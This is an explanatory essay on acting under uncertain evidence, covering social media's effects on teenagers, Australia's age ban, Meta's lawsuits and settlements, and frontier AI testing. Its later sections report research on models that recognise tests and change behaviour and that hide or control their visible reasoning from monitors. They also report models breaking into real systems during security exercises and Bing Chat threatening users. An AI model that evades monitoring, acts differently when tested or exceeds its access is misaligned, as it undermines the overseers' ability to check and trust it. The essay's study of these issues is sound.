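Haidt argues that between about 2010 and 2015 a childhood based on phones replaced one based on play. In Haidt's account, this deprived children of sleep, attention and time with friends, and drew many of them into addictive use. Rates of depression, anxiety and self-harm then rose in several countries at roughly the same time, most steeply among girls. Haidt thinks no other explanation fits that timing. The 2008 financial crisis, for example, came too early, and depression kept rising as employment recovered. Haidt also considers the harm collective. A girl who quits Instagram on her own may lose touch with her friends, so an experiment that takes individuals off the platform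 can fail to measure what would happen if the whole group left together.

Odgers replied that hundreds of researchers had looked for effects as large as Haidt's account requires and had found either no effects or small, mixed ones. In studies that followed young people over time, those who already had mental health problems tended to use social media more, or differently, which suggests that poor mental health may affect social media use rather than the reverse. Odgers considered economic hardship, violence and social isolation better-supported explanations of poor mental health, and worried that blaming phones would distract from them. Odgers also wrote that the platforms needed considerable reform. In an earlier review, which Boing Boing (2019) summarised, Odgers and a colleague had found that being online benefits some children and raises the risks for others, such as those with existing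 mental health problems.

Both sides accept that platforms harm some children, but they disagree about whether platforms caused a general rise in mental illness and how much evidence that claim needs. In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent health across the population. In 2024, Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect that he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and Zachary Rausch objected that he had mixed trials lasting several weeks with trials lasting only a few days, when heavy users may feel worse because they miss social media.

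### Why better data did not end the dispute

Part of the difficulty was measuring social media use. One of the American surveys Orben used had a single question covering time spent on games consoles, texting, YouTube, Facebook and other computer use outside schoolwork. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that two hours of homework in the afternoon and two hours of scrolling at ten at night would count the same. People are also bad at estimating their own use. *Adolescents’ online communication and well-being*, a study of Finnish pupils, lists this among its limitations and cites a review's conclusion that self-reports are not a valid substitute for measured use. Random mistakes make a correlation look weaker than it is, but if unhappy teenagers overestimate their screen time more than others do, the correlation will look too strong. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual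 survey methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions.

Averages also made harm harder to detect. For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) asked a few dozen Dutch teenagers about their mood six times a day for a week. After browsing social media without posting, 46 per cent felt better, 10 per cent felt worse and 44 per cent felt no different. If that pattern holds more widely, an average would hide the one teenager in ten who feels worse. But the sample was small, and the study measured short-term mood, not depression.

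By the time researchers had good methods, there was also no comparable group of teenagers without social media. Those who stay off it differ from their classmates in other ways, such as having stricter parents, and even a teenager who quits lives among users. Braghieri and colleagues could avoid this problem only because Facebook originally opened college by college.

The companies held the best records of what users saw and did. Meta made the 2020 experiment possible by recruiting the participants, deactivating their accounts and supplying data on their behaviour. Its agreement with the outside academics gave them the final say over the analysis and the text. Researchers without such an agreement had far less data.

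### Australia's ban

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. This created a chance to observe what happens when a whole age group loses access. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is evaluating the policy over two years with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares answers that 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents gave just before the ban and about three months after it began.

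The share of children with an account on a restricted platform fell only from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. Half of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 per cent said it had estimated their age wrongly. The children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing did not measurably change. About 65 per cent said the ban had not affected them, 20 per cent reported a negative effect and 11.5 per cent a positive one.

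These results are very weak evidence on whether social media is harmful. Only one child in ten had lost access to an account. If each of those children had improved by 0.1 standard deviations, more than in either of Allcott's experiments, the average across all the children would have risen by only about 0.01. A survey of 803 children cannot detect a change that small.

A study by other researchers, which BMJ Group announced in June 2026, followed 408 Australians aged 12 to 17. More than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, many of them through their own accounts. That figure is much higher than the regulator's 42 per cent because it counts use as well as account ownership and leaves out the youngest children. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds, but rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those old enough to be exempt.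 A partly effective ban could produce that difference, but the sample is too small and too concentrated in one state to show that the ban caused it.

Supporters of the ban measured success differently. Haidt and two colleagues pointed out that platforms had removed 4.7 million accounts, which they estimated belonged to 2.5 million children, according to Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that the regulator nevertheless found serious compliance failures at five platforms, with many children keeping accounts or opening new ones. In a survey for the Family Online Safety Institute's *Australia Social Media Ban* (2026), most parents and children reported benefits for children's mental health, although half the children kept at least some accounts. Their belief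 that the ban helped is weaker evidence than a change on a wellbeing scale, and the regulator found no such change.

Some early changes fit Haidt's idea that the problem is collective. The share of children who agreed that those without social media were missing out fell from 43 to 36 per cent. But among children who still used social media, the share whose parents did not know rose from 23 to 33 per cent. The regulator scheduled another survey for the end of 2026 and a final one for the end of 2027. If the platforms enforce the age limit by then, those surveys will be a much better test.

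### What Meta knew

The evidence that moved prosecutors came from inside Meta. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published leaked company research on Instagram. In one internal survey, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The survey relied on self-reports and had no comparison group, so it was weaker evidence of harm than the published experiments. But it showed that Meta had reason for concern while it was telling the public that its products were safe.

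The leak led attorneys general from both parties to investigate, and in 2023 a group of states sued. The states then obtained internal documents through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant records. Their case relied heavily on the research and messages in those documents, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

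Similar documents emerged in lawsuits by school districts. In November 2025 Reuters reported on filings describing Project Mercury, an internal study that Meta ran with the survey firm Nielsen in about 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. The filings quoted an employee who compared this to tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. Staff had suggested internally that bad publicity about the company influenced the participants' answers.

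The worry about method was reasonable, because people who expect to feel better without Facebook may report that they do. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by having their control group quit for a week as well, and still found a small benefit. Meta could have repeated its study with a better design. By keeping the result private, it also prevented anyone else from doing so when outside researchers had very few experiments to go on.

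### Verdicts, a nuisance ruling and a settlement

Four legal outcomes followed in 2026, each resting on a different kind of decision.

The first was a personal injury case in Los Angeles, which went to trial in January. The jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a 20-year-old woman with products designed to keep her hooked and awarded $6 million, Claims Journal reports. TikTok and Snap had settled shortly before the trial. Because the case concerned the design of the products, it avoided much of Section 230's protection.

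In March a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta. The jurors decided that the company knew it was damaging children's mental health, and that it had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its services, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

On 6 August, in the second phase of that case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid treated the harm as a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air. He compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to their pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention programmes, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). He also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. He did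 not restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or algorithmic recommendations, reasoning that banning features that competitors also use would put Meta at a disadvantage. Meta said it would appeal. The two New Mexico awards total $942 million, less than six days of the company's 2025 profit of about $60 billion, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

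The settlement with most of the other states came on 26 August, just over a week into the federal trial in Oakland and before Mark Zuckerberg had testified. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the design changes for users under 18, which needed a court's approval:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift
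- no notifications during school hours or at night, unless the user changes the setting
- no visible counts of likes and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- a feed without personalised recommendations, for those who choose it
- an independent auditor who can report concerns to the states

Meta would pay over ten years. Ortutay and colleagues report that about 30 per cent of the money, or $5.3 billion, depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and together paying the same amount. If they agree, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block grows to nine hours. The other 70 per cent of the money comes to roughly $1.3 billion a year, compared with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. California's total of $17 billion is lower than the widely reported $18 billion, probably because its list of states omits Texas.

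Critics thought the terms did not fix the main problem. Florida refused to join, and its attorney general called the payments "peanuts". EPIC objected that Meta can still use data on teenagers' behaviour to keep them on the app, and that teenagers will get the personalised feed unless they or their parents choose otherwise. The large trials provide little evidence for these limits, because they tested going without a platform for weeks rather than limiting use to two hours a day.

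### Why a verdict is not a scientific finding

An American civil jury decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, based on the evidence the two sides present. The Los Angeles jurors decided whether particular products had harmed one woman and whether the companies were at fault. Their verdict can be right even if the average effect on all users is close to zero, and it provides no estimate of that average. A case about deception can depend even less on the size of the harm, since a company can break the law by hiding a risk that turns out to be small.

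Judge Biedscheid came closer to the scientific question when he concluded that Meta had helped cause a mental health crisis among young people in New Mexico. But he had to decide on the evidence before him, whereas researchers can wait for better studies, and many have left the question open.

A settlement decides even less, because it ends the case before the court rules on the claims. Meta had strong reasons to settle whatever it believed about the science. Settling would spare its executives from testifying, and the company faced many other cases. After one Kentucky school district settled, about 1,200 remained, and Bloomberg Intelligence put the technology companies' theoretical liability in the school cases at almost $400 billion. The size of a settlement reflects these risks as well as the strength of the evidence.

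### How long proof took

Much of the delay came between an event and the publication of evidence about it.

| Evidence | Years studied | Year it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's arrival at colleges (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin) | 2004–2005 | 2022 |
| Surveys of adolescents (Orben and Przybylski) | 2007–2016 | 2019 |
| First large deactivation experiment (Allcott and three colleagues) | 2018 | 2020 |
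| Meta's internal deactivation study | about 2020 | 2025 |
| Larger deactivation experiment (Allcott and colleagues) | 2020 | 2025 |
| First results from Australia's ban (eSafety) | 2025–2026 | 2026 |

The strongest evidence on the effects of a platform's arrival appeared 18 years after the first students joined. By then the product had changed so much that the finding could not establish what current platforms do. If a government had waited for this evidence, most of a generation would have grown up before it acted, but in 2006 it would have had little evidence on which to base a rule about teenage depression.

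Research on average effects had little influence on American institutions. Officials responded to leaked documents, individual stories and signs that Meta knew more than it admitted, and five years still passed between the leak and the settlement. Australia's parliament passed its ban in 2024, while Haidt and Odgers were still arguing over the research.

The experiments are strong evidence that social media affects mood, at least for adults on Facebook. Researchers still dispute how much it harms teenagers, whether a minority suffers most of the damage, and how much of the rise in depression it explains. Nobody yet knows whether the new age limits and design changes will help. Social media is therefore a better guide to how long it can take to find out about harm than to how large the harm is. The Meta documents also suggest that earlier evidence of AI's diffuse harms might come from companies,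 which can test their products on users years before outsiders can.

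## Acting before the evidence is in

A government that waited for good evidence about how social media affects teenagers would have waited until the platforms had billions of users. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this general problem the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's development, changing it is easy, but nobody can predict its social effects. By the time those effects are visible, the economy and daily life depend on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive.

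The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* distinguishes between the knowledge and the control a government needs. The government has to know which measures would reduce a risk, what they would cost and what new risks they might create. Control requires technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. Some of these can hold steady or grow as a technology spreads. American states could have sued Facebook in 2010, but few voters would have seen a reason to. Political support grew as the harm did, but so did the cost of changing the product.

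Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, so he advised governments and companies to favour decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct. By that standard, offering a new model through the developer's own servers is better than publishing its weights, because the developer can still withdraw the model.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities faster than researchers gather evidence about the risks. Governments may impose useless or damaging rules if they act on thin evidence, but they may leave people unprotected if they wait for strong evidence. Collingridge worried mainly that by the time a government acted, the technology would be too entrenched to change. The evidence dilemma arises even if the technology can still be changed, because the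 harm may come before strong evidence does. The report's first edition, in 2025, noted two partial solutions: safeguards that take effect when specified warning signs appear, and a requirement that developers provide evidence of safety before release.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out a method for deciding when to wait for information. Their example was a wild area that nobody could restore once it was developed. A government that develops too little of the area this year can develop more next year, but it cannot undo too much development. Leaving the area alone therefore has an additional value, known as option value, because the government can decide later with better information. This is true even if the government does not mind risk.

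A small example applies the idea to a new technology, which can be used for up to two periods and yields benefits worth 10 in each. It has a 0.1 chance of being harmful, and one period of use is enough to find out. The government can release it immediately and withdraw it if it proves harmful, or hold it back for one period while researchers find out whether it is safe, and release it only if it is.

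Suppose that the harm costs 50 and stops when the government withdraws the technology. Releasing immediately is worth

10 − (0.1 × 50) + (0.9 × 10) = 14

The last term is 9 because there is a 0.1 chance that the government has withdrawn the technology by the second period. Waiting gives up all the first-period benefits and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so release is the better choice.

Now suppose that the harm is permanent and costs 500, as a loss of 50 per period would if nobody could stop it for ten periods. Releasing immediately is worth

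10 − (0.1 × 500) + (0.9 × 10) = −31

Waiting is still worth 9, because a government that learns the truth first never releases the harmful technology.

This assumes researchers learn something during the wait. If they do not, the government faces the same gamble one period later. With the smaller harm, releasing the technology is then worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the government should release it. With the larger harm, releasing it would be worth 10 − 50 = −40, so the government should never release it and gets 0.

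| Policy | Harm costs 50 and stops on withdrawal | Harm costs 500 and is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, withdraw if harmful | 14 | −31 |
| Wait and find out | 9 | 9 |
| Wait and find out nothing | 5 | 0 |

Releasing immediately is the best choice with the smaller harm, whatever researchers could learn by waiting, and the worst choice with the larger one. In between, the best choice can depend entirely on whether anyone learns during the delay. With a harm of 150, releasing immediately is worth 4, while waiting is worth 9 if researchers find the answer and 0 if they do not, so a pause that nobody uses for research would be worse than no pause.

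### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Two economic models of AI adoption reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society does not know whether a technology will lead to a disaster and becomes more confident as time passes without one, however widely companies use it. The best course is then to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because it has more to lose by committing before it knows whether a disaster will happen. Companies that do not pay for all the damage they cause will adopt too quickly. A single rule for every industry would help but usually not be enough, since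 a disaster would do more damage in some industries than in others.

Joshua Gans replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that regulators may learn about harms mainly by watching people use the technology. Faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals harms sooner, especially if people can reverse the adoption. This case is the bottom row of the table, where waiting brings no information. Even in this case, the argument for speed fails if the harm is large and permanent, because never releasing the technology is worth 0 and releasing it is worth −31.

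Social media fits Gans's assumption well. Researchers needed real users to find out what Facebook did to people's moods, and keeping it inside American colleges for another five years would have revealed little about 13-year-olds with smartphones. But what they could learn also depended on how Facebook was introduced. The best evidence on the effects of its arrival came from its staggered opening at colleges, which nobody had planned as an experiment. If a government had required platforms to open in stages and measure the results, it could have had that evidence more than a decade earlier.

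A staged release can also help with severe harms if the harm is proportional to the number of users. In the example, a first-period trial with a tenth of the users would bring benefits of 1 and an expected harm of 5, followed by a net benefit of 9 in the second period. The net total of 5 is better than never releasing the technology. Much of the harm from a badly designed companion chatbot would probably grow in proportion to its number of users, but the harm from a model that could help someone start a pandemic would not, because a single user might be enough to cause one.

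### Evidence from tests before release

Researchers could not have measured the main effects of social media in a laboratory in advance, because those effects depend on who else is using it. By contrast, testers can look for some dangers of frontier AI before release, for example by asking a model to find flaws in software or to correct a faulty laboratory procedure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release.

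A government can learn about these dangers by waiting, and the wait may be short. Suppose a test takes a tenth of the first period and never rejects a safe technology. If it also catches every harmful one, testing and releasing whatever passes is worth 17.1 for both the small and the large harm, more than any policy in the table. With the permanent harm of 500, this policy is still worth 12.2 if the test catches nine in ten harmful technologies. If it catches only half, the policy is worth −7.5, because the harm from the technologies it misses outweighs the benefit from the safe ones. So the reliability of tests matters to the case for requiring them, and even more to the case for releasing whatever passes.

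Such tests cannot measure many of AI's effects. A developer can check whether a chatbot encourages a simulated user to stay up all night, but cannot simulate how a generation that grew up with chatbots will make friends. Evidence on those effects will come from studying populations, as it did for social media.

### How much a passed test establishes

The evaluators who examine frontier models most closely have doubts about what their tests show. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that as of July 2026 its models' misalignment (a tendency to pursue aims that the developer did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do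 so much harm. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were unsure that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Models will become more capable, so a favourable result in July is little evidence about the models of the following year. METR also worked only from Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

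It is becoming harder to show that a model is weak. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities a model needs for AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. A rule that takes effect when a model crosses a warning threshold fails if nobody can tell in time whether the model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

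Frontier models also increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of research that included 25 expert interviews. When AISI published it in May 2026, oversight methods still largely worked, but they depended on features that later models might lack. For example, models write out much of their reasoning in text that people can read, which helps testers distinguish a model that behaves well from one that only appears to. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these features were weakening in the models AISI had tested, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that models were solving more hard problems without visible reasoning and had become better at controlling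 what their reasoning revealed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models may have hidden abilities, may change behaviour suddenly as they grow, and may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Some of the reassurance about current models came from releasing them. METR also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that one of its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed based on the company's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence gathered after release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. This is learning by using, as in Gans's model, applied to a severe risk. It worked because the AI model turned out not to be dangerous. If it had been, the public could have been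 harmed before anyone found out.

Testing also carries risk. After disclosing three cases in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises, Anthropic found a fourth, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in all four cases testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

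These limits weaken the tests' evidence that a model is safe more than their evidence that it is dangerous. A model that breaks into a well-defended system during a test is clearly able to do so, but one that fails might still succeed under other conditions. Regulators therefore have good reason to act when a test finds a dangerous capability, and less reason to approve a model because a test found none.

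### Rules that produce evidence

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Newsom said that the state's approach had to be "based on empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had opposed the bill because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

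Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, respond that the available evidence depends partly on the rules. Companies disclose what suits them. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the product without publishing an account of what went wrong. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, and a technology that will eventually fail may first build up a good record, as the space shuttle Challenger did by flying nine times before it exploded in 1986.

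Casper and colleagues' solution is to treat two kinds of rule differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a certain use. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register a model or write a risk assessment. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence at much lower cost. They list 15 process rules, including registration, outside risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States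 only one, a government AI institute.

They also explain why companies would not write such documents voluntarily. Lawyers warn engineers against recording a danger in an email, because an opposing lawyer may later read it to a jury. A company that investigates its product can therefore fare worse in court than one that never looked. The Meta cases strengthened this incentive, since the states relied heavily on the company's own research. An AI developer that studies how its chatbot affects lonely users might conclude from those cases that skipping the study would have been safer. If the law requires the study, the developer can't make that choice.

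This argument assumes that process rules impose little burden and that somebody can use the resulting documents to reach a decision. The first assumption is plausible for frontier developers, because the largest have already publicly committed to risk assessments, and Casper and colleagues would exempt smaller ones based on the cost or computation of training. METR's reviews cast some doubt on the second, because even an extensive risk report left the central question about misalignment open. However, the reviews did show exactly which evidence was missing, which outsiders could not have known without a report to examine. Process rules are therefore easy to justify early, but they do not stop a dangerous release by themselves. If the first clear evidence of a danger could be a catastrophe, a government also needs the power to delay a model on weaker evidence.

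Some scholars who had asked for stronger evidence have moved towards a similar position. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers make strong commitments. Casper and colleagues called the article's proposed next steps too vague to carry out, and criticised it for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to AI companies. In 2025, a larger group led by Bommasani published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science*, arguing that policy should help generate evidence as well as respond to it. Their proposals include encouraging tests before release, making developers disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith.

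People still disagree about how strong the evidence must be before a government imposes burdensome limits. A high standard is sensible if evidence will arrive while the harm is still small or reversible. Rules that generate evidence make this more likely, and they may be enough for harms that build up slowly. But if a harm arrives all at once, a government that holds to a high standard will act only after the harm has happened.

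### The case for a light touch

Defenders of American internet policy argue that it was right given what anyone could have known at the time. In the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that no legislator thirty years ago foresaw the size of online commerce or the number of small businesses that would depend on it. A regulator who must approve each new service in advance can judge only the uses that somebody has thought of. A licensing board in 2001 would probably not have approved an encyclopedia that anyone could edit. The harm from such caution is also nearly invisible, because Congress can hear from people harmed by existing products but not from people who would have benefited from products that were never built.

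Early rules might also have addressed the wrong harm. In July 2006, two months before Facebook opened to the public, the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 for the Deleting Online Predators Act, which would have made schools and libraries with federal internet subsidies restrict minors' access to social networks. The Senate never passed it. Congress was worried about strangers contacting children, which was a real danger, but the bill would have done nothing about feeds that rank posts for engagement. The United States was likely to get early regulation of this kind, and it would have changed little about what critics now regret.

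ITIF makes the same argument by pointing to present disagreements. People disagree about whether platforms should have removed more harmful posts or fewer. Some would have banned targeted advertising, though users might then have had to pay. Even where most people share a goal, such as privacy, Congress remains deadlocked over whether individuals may sue, whether federal law should override state law and whether companies must ask before collecting data. Rules can also backfire, as when a law against online sex trafficking put sex workers in danger. ITIF doubts that legislators who cannot agree after twenty years of experience could have agreed at the start.

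The question also counts against waiting. Two decades of evidence have not settled these disagreements, because many are about values, and more evidence about AI will not settle them either. ITIF is right that an early social media law might have been bad. To show that delay was better, it would also need to show that a later law would be an improvement, and Congress has still not passed one.

Doubts about the probability of harm are a more serious problem for early regulation. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk from AI systems as capable as people, because there are no past data to check the estimate against. In the two-period example, the probability of 0.1 was invented, and the answer depends on it. If a permanent harm of 500 has a probability of 0.01, releasing immediately is worth 14.9 and waiting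 only 9.9. Waiting becomes the better policy only when the probability is above 0.02, so anyone who cannot tell a 1 per cent risk from a 3 per cent risk cannot use this formula to decide. But a government that allows the release is also betting that the probability is below 2 per cent, with no more data to support it.

The venture capitalist Martin Casado asks for a narrower kind of proof. He wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with ordinary computers. This is the right quantity to measure, because a model that provides only what a search engine can find adds little danger. However, testers can measure it only if they have access to the model and to people willing to attempt a task with and without its help. A government that demands this evidence without requiring developers to cooperate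 may never get it.

Londono supports voluntary agreements under which most frontier developers let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, examine models before launch, but he objects to a licensing system like the one for medicines. Even under this light-touch approach, then, evidence before release is worth having. Voluntary testing is sufficient only if developers keep cooperating when a bad result would delay a profitable model, and if any harm the tests miss can be corrected without unacceptable damage. Both conditions are plausible for most uses of AI, such as a new tutoring app. But if a model might help someone make a biological weapon, the harm could not be corrected in this way, and cooperation is then too important to leave to each company's choice.

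Option value applies to regulation too, because laws can be hard to reverse. A licensing system creates officials and established firms with an interest in keeping it. The permissive approach of Section 230 has also survived for thirty years, despite critics in both parties. A legislature unsure about AI can limit the harm from a mistake by having a law expire after five years unless its supporters show that it is still useful. It can also put an expiry date on an exemption, so that developers must return with evidence that the exemption has done no serious harm.

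## How fast the technology changes and how fast law follows

People who say that technology moves faster than law may mean how quickly it gains abilities, how quickly people start using it, or how quickly institutions come to depend on it. A dangerous ability can do damage as soon as one model has it, whereas diffuse harm grows with the number of users. Dependence, which was Collingridge's main concern, makes the technology expensive to change later.

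The fastest change in social media was in its number of users. Facebook had a billion users six years after it opened to the public, but its basic design changed only occasionally. The table compares the main changes at Facebook and Instagram, which Facebook bought in 2012, with recent measurements of frontier models. Each measurement is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

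| Facebook and Instagram | Frontier models |
|---|---|
| September 2006: the news feed gathers friends' activity on one page | August 2025: GPT-5, about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| February 2009: the like button | February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours |
| October 2009: popular posts, not the newest, come first by default | May 2026: evaluators warn that they cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours |
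| August 2020: Instagram introduces short videos called Reels | November 2026: evaluators add much longer and more open-ended tasks |

The left column covers 14 years and the right column 15 months. Facebook also made many smaller changes, including a ranking adjustment in January 2018 that affected the feeds of about two billion people. But a law about ranked feeds written in 2010 would still describe the product today, whereas a law written in August 2025 for models that can do two hours of programming would have been out of date by the following spring.

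AI is also spreading quickly. Kreps noted in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies* (2024) that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users faster than any earlier app. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue shows that customers find the products useful, but it is weak evidence that they depend on them, since a company can spend heavily on AI tools and still be able to work without them.

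### What the task lengths measure

The figures in the right-hand column come from METR, which explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to complete most of the tasks and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β is 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon has an 80 per cent chance of success on tasks of only about 1.2 hours, which is roughly the pattern for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can work unattended. Models usually finish tasks much faster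 than people.

In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) calculated that the time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days (4.3 months) since 2023. This growth rate is more reliable than the horizon estimated for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as people typically differ, the horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

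There were too few long tasks to measure the best models well. The set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to a METR researcher's analysis of the method's errors published in March (METR, 2026). Excluding the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and the researcher suspected that the model was simply very good at a handful of optimisation tasks. METR had also enlarged its task set in January, so part of the rise since GPT-5 may come from the change in measurement.

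Even if we knew exactly how long each task takes people, a steady doubling of AI time horizons would not mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

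Kinniment and colleagues published an update in November 2026 that aimed to cover more of what the older tasks missed. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), abilities such as coding are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best when software can check the answer, so progress on checkable tasks may not carry over fully to other tasks.

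Data from inside the companies suggest a large gap between how AI performs on benchmarks and how it performs at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extended the METR trend to September 2026 using a broader index of benchmark scores, and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability. OpenAI's estimate for its own research work was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and Google's was about 9 minutes. The comparison mixes different kinds of task, and the 26.7 hours are an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary work, and that its human testers know as little about the project as a new employee would. Naam's figures are a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to replace an employee for three days, but they do not show that the improvement on checkable tasks is illusory.

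### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI does more of the research that produces better AI, the doubling time may become shorter than it has been. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

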